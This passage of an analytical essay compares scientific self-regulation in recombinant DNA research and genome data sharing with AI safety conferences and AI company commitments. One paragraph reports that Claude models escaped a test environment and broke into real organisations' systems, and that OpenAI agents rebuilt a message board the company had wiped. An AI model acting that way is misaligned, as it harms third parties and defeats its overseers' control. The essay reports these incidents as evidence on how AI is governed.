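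Pressure also contributed to the relaxing of the rules. By late 1977 some of the scientists who had signed the 1974 letter were telling legislators that their fears had been exaggerated and that Congress should not regulate the research. They may well have been right about the risk, but they had a strong interest in saying so. The NIH published its plan for a systematic risk assessment programme in April 1979, several months after it had begun to relax the rules. The K-12 exemption of 1981 followed a letter from representatives of local biosafety committees, which had to handle the paperwork.

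International competition pushed in the same direction. British parliamentarians worried that controls would disadvantage their researchers, and Australia relaxed its guidelines in line with the American and British ones. In April 1979 scientists met at Wye College in Kent to discuss the risks. Russell calls this a very biased meeting of people who mostly agreed. He sees it as an attempt by many scientists to undo the consequences of Asilomar, which suggests that invitational meetings can be as useful for loosening norms as for setting them.

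The evidence suggests that new knowledge justified most of the relaxation, while pressure affected its timing and perhaps the breadth of the 1981 exemption. Pressure alone would not explain why the toxin and drug-resistance rules survived. The lack of accidents does not show that the precautions prevented any, because the same experiments would probably have been harmless in an ordinary laboratory. The system was able to change a rule without losing control of the field, but it never had to tighten one quickly after bad news.

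### The Bermuda agreement

Statements are adopted more easily when funders attend, as a February 1996 meeting shows. About fifty scientists and officials in the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, met in Bermuda at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the largest sequencing centres, proposed that everyone release new data almost immediately. They had already done this with the genome of a small worm, where daily sharing helped laboratories find errors and avoid duplicating work.

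The participants agreed that centres should release assembled DNA sequences longer than 1,000 letters as soon as possible, preferably every day, and submit finished sequences to public databases immediately. Funders turned this into a requirement to release data within 24 hours. This was a sharp change, because scientists normally keep data until they publish, often for months or years. Rapid release also left very little time to seek patents on newly found genes, which was part of its purpose.

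The rule was easy to check because a database records the date of each deposit, so a colleague in another country could see whether a centre had released anything that week. By contrast, nobody could tell from a distance whether a biologist was using the right safety cabinet.

According to the historian Kathryn Maxson Jones and her colleagues, the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing. Both funders wrote the principles into formal policies by early 1998. Germany, France and Japan had or were planning rules on access to publicly funded data that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

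Within the project, centres kept the agreement well. The largest ones automated their releases, so data went out unless a scientist intervened. But Mark Adams and Craig Venter argued in *Science* in 1996 that requiring scientists to release raw data before peer review could spread errors. Scientists at the sequencing centres also worried that outsiders would analyse the data and publish first. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and researchers reaffirmed rapid release but asked users to respect the data producers' wish to publish the first full analysis.

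As with recombinant DNA, the rule did not bind a privately funded company. Celera, founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome and headed by Venter, used the public project's data but restricted access to its own. The economist Heidi Williams later found 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development on genes that Celera had sequenced first than on genes that the public project had sequenced first. This suggests that open release had benefits.

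The Bermuda participants had an easier task than Berg's because they required scientists to share data rather than defer experiments. A centre that released its data still did the experiment, got credit for it and received everyone else's data in return, while a biologist who deferred an experiment got nothing comparable. The 24-hour rule also depended on a project with a common goal and two dominant funders. The NIH's 2014 policy for human genomic data from other studies allowed researchers to hold data back for up to six months.

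## What the 2015 and 2017 AI meetings changed

If the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and the Asilomar conference in January 2017 changed AI research, they did so by making AI safety a respectable subject, bringing money to it and introducing people who later worked together. No agency turned the conferences' texts into grant conditions, as the NIH had done with the 1975 statement.

A graduate student who wants to study an odd question has to consider what a hiring committee will think. Studying it is less risky once the heads of well-known laboratories have publicly called the question important. The same names may also reassure a donor who cannot judge the science. These effects need no enforcement, but they are hard to measure, because a persuasive book or a striking demonstration may also have influenced the student that year.

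### A sceptical panel in 2009

AI researchers had already held one meeting at Asilomar on the future of their field. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all computer scientists. The panel split into groups to study long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law, and met in person at the end of February 2009.

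The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site partly for its symbolism. But they thought the comparison with 1975 extended only to the general idea of scientific responsibility. AI researchers had no moratorium to resolve and were openly calling their progress "somewhat disappointing".

Most panelists doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The group on long-term outcomes suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. But panelists also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and on the danger that criminals or hostile governments would build AI into malicious software.

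So the panel made some worries more respectable and others less so. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running Stanford programme back to the panel. At least five panel members later went to Puerto Rico, and Horvitz and Selman served on the committee that organised the scientific programme there.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for it. The first morning had four review talks, on law, economics, how to create human-level AI, and the long-term future. Four longer sessions followed, each with a few short talks and a panel discussion.

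| Session | Question | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | How to gain from AI without harming workers | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Human-level AI | Whether, when and how someone will build it | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Intelligence explosion | How likely it is, and how to make it turn out well | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
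| Law and ethics | Who is responsible when autonomous systems cause harm | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

The Future of Life Institute left more than two hours free on each of two afternoons for small groups on the beach. Its caption to the group photograph lists 79 people, including Google's general counsel and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. It also lists people whom mainstream AI researchers seldom met at conferences, such as the Oxford philosopher Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that some guests were still students, including Paul Christiano, who was finishing a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

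Selman's slides for the session on an intelligence explosion are the best record of how opinion had changed. According to *Intelligence Explosion*, most of the panel in 2009 had wanted careful study but seen no urgent need for action, and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason Selman gave was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear.

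Selman also explained why this change of mood had not produced an agreement on limits. In 1975 biologists could reduce the danger considerably by containing their experiments and deferring a few. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because driverless cars also need autonomous control. He considered building safeguards into AI systems more promising, and noted that this offered many interesting research problems.

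The open letter that followed the conference took the same approach. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which supported the conference, gives the text in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". By 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed, including the DeepMind founders and the president of AAAI. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists coverage by the BBC, CNBC and many others.

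Nobody who signed had to stop or change anything, so the letter did not set a research norm.

The accompanying document on research priorities was probably more useful to scientists, because it divided a vague worry into problems they could work on. Some were economic or legal, such as unemployment and liability for driverless cars. The computer science problems fell into four areas. For a cleaning robot, verification means showing that the software does what its designers specified. Validity means specifying the right thing, since a robot rewarded for collecting dirt might empty its bag and collect the same dirt again. Security means keeping attackers from taking over the robot, and control means being able to correct it after it starts to misbehave. A young researcher could publish on any of these without defending a forecast about superintelligence.

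### Where Musk's money went

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. The announcement followed his participation in the conference (CSER, 2015). *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them, so he was committing the money.

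Donors seldom say as plainly as Musk did that a list of names persuaded them. But he had publicly recommended Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence the previous August and was already an adviser to CSER, so he would quite possibly have paid for such research without the conference. The conference probably affected when he gave and who distributed the money.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37. They were to share about $7 million over up to three years, while the institute kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later work. The largest award, about $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a centre for AI policy that Oxford and Cambridge were to run together. The other 36 awards averaged about $150,000. They funded projects that included work on inferring what people want from how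 they behave, on systems that explain their decisions, and on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the institute's call for proposals as the first formal one in the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Its staff thought the applications were strong, but also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. They noticed that the winning projects contained rather little deep learning, the technique behind most of the field's recent progress. Some strong applicants had withdrawn between rounds, perhaps because the institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

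That gap mattered because nearly all the leading AI systems of the following decade used deep learning. The grants helped establish safety as an academic subject but did less to direct it towards the systems that companies would build.

### How much the field owed to the meeting

The field of AI safety grew after 2015. That December, the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a new centre in Cambridge on the future of intelligence, led by Huw Price, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. In 2016 Stuart Russell, who had helped organise the conference, founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to make AI serve human preferences, with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Each grant was comparable in size to the institute's whole first round of grants.

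Open Philanthropy may be the most important link. One of its staff attended the January conference, the organisation named AI a priority in March, and it later became the largest funder of AI safety research. Its staff had already been looking into the subject, so the timing suggests that the conference had an influence but doesn't prove it.

The connections between people also suggest that the Puerto Rico meeting may have influenced later research. In 2017 six researchers published a method for training an AI system on human judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour, and the system learned from their choices what they wanted. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. Two of the six, Christiano and DeepMind's Shane Legg, had attended the meeting, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications.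 But Christiano and Amodei both worked at OpenAI by then, and people so prominent in a small field could easily have met some other way.

The connections made in Puerto Rico did not always lead to caution. Within a year, some of the people who had discussed safe AI there were competing to build AI. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both attended, were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015, and Musk wanted it to be a counterweight to Google.

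Interest in AI safety had other causes that predated the San Juan meeting. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and found a wide audience, and neural networks had been winning image recognition contests since 2012. Selman's slides are strong evidence of these earlier causes, because in them he described a change of opinion that had happened before the conference and attributed it to technical progress. If the institute had never held the meeting, much of the growth in AI safety would probably have happened anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The conference's clearest effects were to show researchers that their colleagues shared the worry and to give donors a list of people to fund.

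### Three of the 2017 principles

CSER (2017) called the Asilomar conference a sequel to Puerto Rico, and its director praised the "strong leadership from the AI community" in drafting the principles. The participants now wrote about how people should develop and use AI instead of recommending research. More than 1,500 people had signed the 23 principles by the end of the month, and later counts reached 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

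These people signed as individuals, so they did not bind their employers. Many of the principles, such as the one that AI should benefit as many people as possible, are also too broad for anyone to break. But three principles concern conduct that outsiders can at least partly observe. The signatories included Hassabis of DeepMind, and Musk and Sutskever of OpenAI, so it is fair to ask what the leading companies had done about those three principles by late 2026.

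The principle on race avoidance says that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". In an August 2017 discussion of the principle, the Future of Life Institute (2017) asked whether companies would have to reveal trade secrets. Companies have since found ways to cooperate. In 2023, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test advanced models before deployment. Hassabis had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

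But competition has also weakened the promises companies made individually. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause if they neared their own danger limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The principle was meant to prevent this kind of behaviour. The pacing proposals of autumn 2026 are a belated attempt to restore some restraint.

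Another principle is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017) explains that this covers only these weapons, not competition between companies. Governments buy weapons, so companies could not have kept this principle by themselves, and it doesn't specify who is responsible for avoiding an arms race. In 2018 DeepMind, its founders and Musk went further and signed a pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google also promised that year not to design AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025.

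The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Some limits remain: Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But when interviewers asked Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that its use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A principle about autonomous weapons does not cover a system that recommends targets for a person to approve, however quickly that person approves them.

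Governments have been slow to act. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty. At a conference in Geneva that November, governments agreed to start drafting rules but, according to The Science Diplomat, did not decide whether these would be binding.

The third principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could make them rapidly more capable or numerous. In 2017 such systems were a remote possibility. By 2026 leading companies were using AI to help develop its successors. But a company could say it had not designed any particular model to improve itself, and nobody has defined "strict".

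Recent incidents suggest that control of AI systems is not yet strict by any ordinary standard. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into the working systems of real organisations. In a separate incident at OpenAI, agents rebuilt a message board after the company had wiped it. A company that cannot keep a model inside a test will have trouble controlling one that can redesign itself, though the systems in these incidents were not doing that.

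Some companies have begun to write more specific rules. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code under which its models must never resist shutdown, exceed their authorised scope, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. An outside tester could catch a model breaking such a rule. But in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had given no company more than a D+ for existential safety, the part of the institute's index that covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

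The institute convened both conferences, and it campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral judge. However, seven independent experts assigned the grades. The institute has at least moved from collecting signatures to checking what companies do.

### California's resolutions

The 2017 principles received their most formal recognition in August 2018, when California's legislature adopted a resolution, ACR 215, supporting all 23. A legislator introduced a similar resolution in June 2023. State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists all the principles and resolves that the legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and public policy.

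The only instruction in the 2023 text is for the chief clerk of the Assembly to send copies of the resolution to its author, so a laboratory could ignore every principle without violating the resolution. This second resolution may not have passed. The database that archives the text records it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the legislative session, when unfinished measures lapse, so the entry may be a mistake.

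By comparison, California's later Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). An official can tell whether a company has missed that deadline. The resolutions may have helped to make AI risk a normal subject for legislators, but the law has force because, like most laws, it states a duty.

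### Later lists and their critics

The 2017 Asilomar principles influenced other lists. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared them with five other documents and reduced the 47 principles in all six to five: doing good, avoiding harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability. Floridi also belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, whose four principles closely resemble all but the first of these. Because the Asilomar list was one of several sources and most of its ideas were not new, it would be hard to credit any sentence in the European guidelines to the meeting.

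Some participants had modest expectations from the start, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who called the principles "just a start" and a work in progress. Critics worried that the work would stop there. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had been in Puerto Rico, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that people disagree about what makes a society healthy, so a principle about respecting its civic processes could be read in many ways. Unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, he wrote, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably.

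Companies' own safety policies have the same weakness to a greater degree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards, and revise those standards on their own. Zhu cites the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's point that ethical principles bind nobody until they become enforceable practice.

These arguments show that a list of principles is a poor substitute for an obligation, but not that the 2017 list replaced one. Showing that would require finding a rule that somebody abandoned because of the list. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether principles affect the decisions of people who read them.

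### Does reading a code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment on that question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40, to imagine joining a company as lead developer.

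The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told 90 people that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, which they showed in a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 brief stories about dilemmas at work and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one story, the developer could download code to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

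The ethics code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In the story about taking software code home, 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay at work. Another story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the ethics code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

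The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of about 50, it would probably not have detected an effect if a code changed one decision in ten. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. But with 11 questions, a gap that large would appear somewhere by chance about a quarter of the time, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

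The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general reminder. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, with no boss or deadline pressing them to act differently. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other professions found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

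More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway. Still, a memorable case may influence people more than a list of rules does.

The experiment applies best to the thousands of people who read the Asilomar principles later. The participants spent days arguing about the wording and then signed in front of colleagues, which may well affect people more than reading a web page. Their companies' records are better evidence of any effect on the participants.

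### Whether AI companies keep their commitments

No one has systematically studied compliance with the 2017 principles, probably because they are hard to break, but researchers have examined later, more specific promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

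The average company satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make no such content passed automatically.

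Companies that had good security but did not disclose it would have scored badly, so the results measure disclosure as well as conduct. They also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest, and the earliest signatories also scored higher than later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. The wording was also ambiguous. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, so a company acting in good faith might not have known whether it was complying.

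Companies made a more definite promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, later joined by four more, each agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached that level of risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025.

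Publishing a framework does not commit a company to keeping it. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of these frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them. Under a strict definition, the companies' own summaries did not clearly disclose 64% of the changes that mattered, and under a lenient one, 30%. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

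A weaker commitment is not always worse, since a company may have dropped a test that proved useless. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. But the difference between weakenings and strengthenings appeared in seven of the eight pairs of versions that Zhu could compare in this way. Companies could remedy it simply by publishing marked-up copies that show every change, as Anthropic already does for its main safety policy.

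The newest promises are easier to check because they have dates. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that set no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. Although the pledges are still voluntary and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, a journalist can ask each company in January for its auditor's name.

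## When a meeting takes the place of public decision

Companies and scientists sometimes promise restraint because they expect a law if they don't. The promise may give the public most of what a law would have, with less trouble, or it may prevent a law that would have achieved much more. Telling which has happened requires some idea of what the law would have done and how much effort it would have taken to pass.

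### Offering just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when an industry can prevent a law in this way. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to lobby for a stricter standard. Lobbying is hard for them because they have to inform themselves, find one another and agree on what to ask for. If they do lobby, the firms lobby against them, and the result depends on how much each side spends. The firms therefore look for the smallest voluntary cut that makes lobbying not worthwhile for consumers.

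Suppose an industry does harm that costs the public 100. A law would cut the harm to 40, but campaigning for it costs 25.

| What happens | Harm | Cost of campaigning | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The public campaigns and gets a law | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| The industry promises a cut to 65 and keeps its word | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| The industry promises a cut to 65 but delivers 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

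If the industry cuts the harm to 65, the public is as well off as it would be with the law, so nobody campaigns and no law comes. The harm is 25 higher than under the law, but the public accepts this because it saves the cost of the campaign. That is a fair trade if the people who suffer the harm are the same people who would have paid for the campaign, but a bad one for those who would never have paid, such as foreigners or later generations.

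If the promise delivers only 85, the public is worse off by 20. Once people find out, they should start campaigning, since spending 25 would still get them a law that saves them 45. An industry therefore gains from a broken promise only while outsiders can't see that it is broken.

The size of the industry's offer depends on how credible the threat of a campaign is. If campaigning cost 10, the industry would have to cut the harm to 50. If it cost more than 60, nobody would campaign and the industry could offer nothing. The odds of success also matter. With an even chance of getting the law, the campaign's cost of 25 plus the expected harm of 70 comes to 95, so the industry can prevent the campaign by cutting the harm to 95. If the chance is below about 42%, the campaign is not worth starting.

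Maxwell and colleagues concluded that both sides gain when firms prevent a law by making voluntary cuts, and that competition law should let firms coordinate those cuts. But they assumed that a firm cannot reverse its cut, for example because it has already built cleaner equipment. People who make a promise at a meeting can usually take it back. If the public thinks the industry is equally likely to keep its promise or to deliver 85, it will expect 75 from a promise of 65, and the industry would have to promise 45 to prevent a campaign. Having eminent people at the meeting may persuade the public to trust a promise without making it harder to break.

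The theory has some empirical support. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in the working-paper version, studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms did more where a campaign was more likely. But the federal government had also begun to publish what each plant released, and firms may have been responding to embarrassment as much as to the threat of a law.

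### The chemical industry's promise

American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. The industry's trade association made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

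In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

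Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made a firm improve faster, and by their relative measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture, though King and Lenox tried to account for this by also comparing each firm with itself over time. The codes also covered more than emissions. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents.

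Incentives explain much of this. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A dirty firm that joins therefore benefits from the better reputation that other firms earn. Companies can also use membership as a reason to refuse stricter practices. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide had done this with Responsible Care.

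### A city council takes up recombinant DNA

Soon after the 1975 conference, biologists faced a real threat of legislation, first from the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments at P3, the second-highest containment level under the NIH guidelines. The opponents included Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. The building where they worked had an infestation of tiny ants that nobody could get rid of, which made assurances about sealed rooms less convincing.

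After a local newspaper reported the quarrel, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Maxine Singer came to explain them. Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but in July the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a three-month moratorium on work at the two highest levels, and later extended it. Both universities complied.

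The city manager then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom did this kind of research. A former mayor who ran a fuel-oil business chaired it. The other members included a doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked as a nurse, and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy. The board met for about four months, and in one session that resembled a trial, it questioned scientists from both sides.

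Their unanimous report of January 1977 let P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with additions, such as extra tests of the bacteria and a city committee to oversee the laboratories. The council put this into an ordinance in February and banned P4 work. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind.

The residents took about seven months to reach nearly the same answer as the scientists. Even so, they insisted that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They handled the wider questions no better than the organisers of Asilomar had. They acknowledged that the dispute raised deep philosophical issues but said that these lay outside their remit of public health.

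The law did not drive the research away either. When the company Biogen wanted to set up in Cambridge, the council amended the ordinance in 1981 to cover industrial work, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Laboratories there still need a city permit. Universities and venture capital would have attracted companies anyway, but the episode is evidence against the fear that local politicians would seriously harm the field.

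### The bills in Congress

Scientists were more worried that every city would write different rules. Maryland and New York passed state laws, and several towns held their own hearings. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies, chaired by NIH director Donald Fredrickson, concluded that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Many biologists were willing to accept a new law if it overrode local rules.

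Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an independent national commission, with most members from outside the field, to license and inspect laboratories, and would have let states and cities keep stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers's bill would have left the power with the health department, which includes the NIH, and overridden most local rules. Both bills would have covered companies.

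The scientists organised quickly, and Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinated the lobbying. In June 1977, 137 participants in a Gordon Conference signed an open letter warning Congress against rigid legislation. Roy Curtiss, who had wanted tighter rules than almost anyone in 1974, had written to Fredrickson in April that he no longer thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become dangerous. Lobbyists also circulated the chairman's letter from that June's Falmouth meeting, and unpublished work in which Stanley Cohen and Shing Chang got bacteria to cut and join foreign DNA inside their own cells. They argued that if nature already made such combinations, the laboratory ones were not so novel. Critics replied that the experiment's conditions were highly artificial.

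Senator Adlai Stevenson III criticised Kennedy's bill in September, and within days Kennedy withdrew his support for it, saying the evidence had changed since his committee approved it. A weaker House bill, which would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone for two years, got through committee in 1978 but never reached a full House vote. That June, Kennedy, Stevenson and four other senators asked the health department to see what it could do under existing law. Congress adjourned in October without passing any such legislation.

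Lobbying only partly explains why no law passed. Supporters of a law could not agree on whether cities should be free to set stricter rules, and no accident occurred to hurry them. The guidelines already covered most of the research, so a law could add less, and companies said they would follow them.

The perceived danger had also fallen. Suppose people came to estimate the harm at 20 instead of 100, and thought a law would cut it to 8. The law would then be worth only 12 to them, less than the 25 a campaign costs, so they would drop the matter even if nobody had promised them anything. A law that fails to pass for this reason looks the same from outside as one that an industry has bought off.

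### Two readings of the outcome

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, thought scientists had kept control of a decision that belonged to the public. In her 1994 book *Molecular Politics* and earlier articles, she argued that they had defined the problem as laboratory safety and then declared it solved. The NIH, which paid for the research and wanted it to succeed, also regulated it. Questions about weapons, the alteration of human beings and the commercial use of the technique dropped out of the discussion.

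Her best evidence comes from the transcripts of closed meetings on the hazards. At one in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 1976, participants discussed concentrating on epidemics, because the public feared them and they were the danger scientists could most confidently rule out. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one participant said. The public afterwards heard less about other dangers, such as illness in a single laboratory worker.

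Fredrickson and Paul Berg saw the lack of a statute as a success because agencies could revise guidelines as experimental results came in, whereas Congress might have passed a law based on the fears of 1977 and left it unchanged for decades. They could point out that the NIH had relaxed its rules in stages from the end of 1978. The 1978 revision also required every local biosafety committee to include at least two people with no other tie to the institution, which gave the public some formal role.

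The British record counts against part of this defence. British controls rested on a statute, yet officials loosened them at roughly the same pace as the NIH loosened its own. So rules could be flexible as long as legislators left the details to someone else, and Kennedy's commission would have had the power to set those details.

Britain is also a problem for Wright's argument. The British group included trade unionists and representatives of the public, yet it too spent most of its time on containment. A broader American commission might have done the same. One of the lost questions also soon came back. In 1980 the heads of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, and a presidential commission responded in 1982 with *Splicing Life*, a report on altering human genes.

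The timing of the retreat favours Wright. Kennedy gave up his bill in September 1977, well before the NIH's own tests with a mouse virus, whose results came out in 1979. But the Falmouth participants had drawn on decades of experience with *E. coli*, so the senators were not acting on assurances alone. Their offices' papers might show whether they read the evidence or only counted the letters. A more decisive test would have come if an experiment in 1979 had turned out to be dangerous. The NIH would then have had to impose strict rules on companies it did not fund, during a race for profitable products. Fredrickson and Berg's case depends on the NIH being able to do this, which was never tested.

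### Influenza in Geneva, 2012

In 2011 two groups of virologists made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The natural virus seldom passed from person to person, but it had killed about 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections. Both groups had NIH funding and wanted to publish their results.

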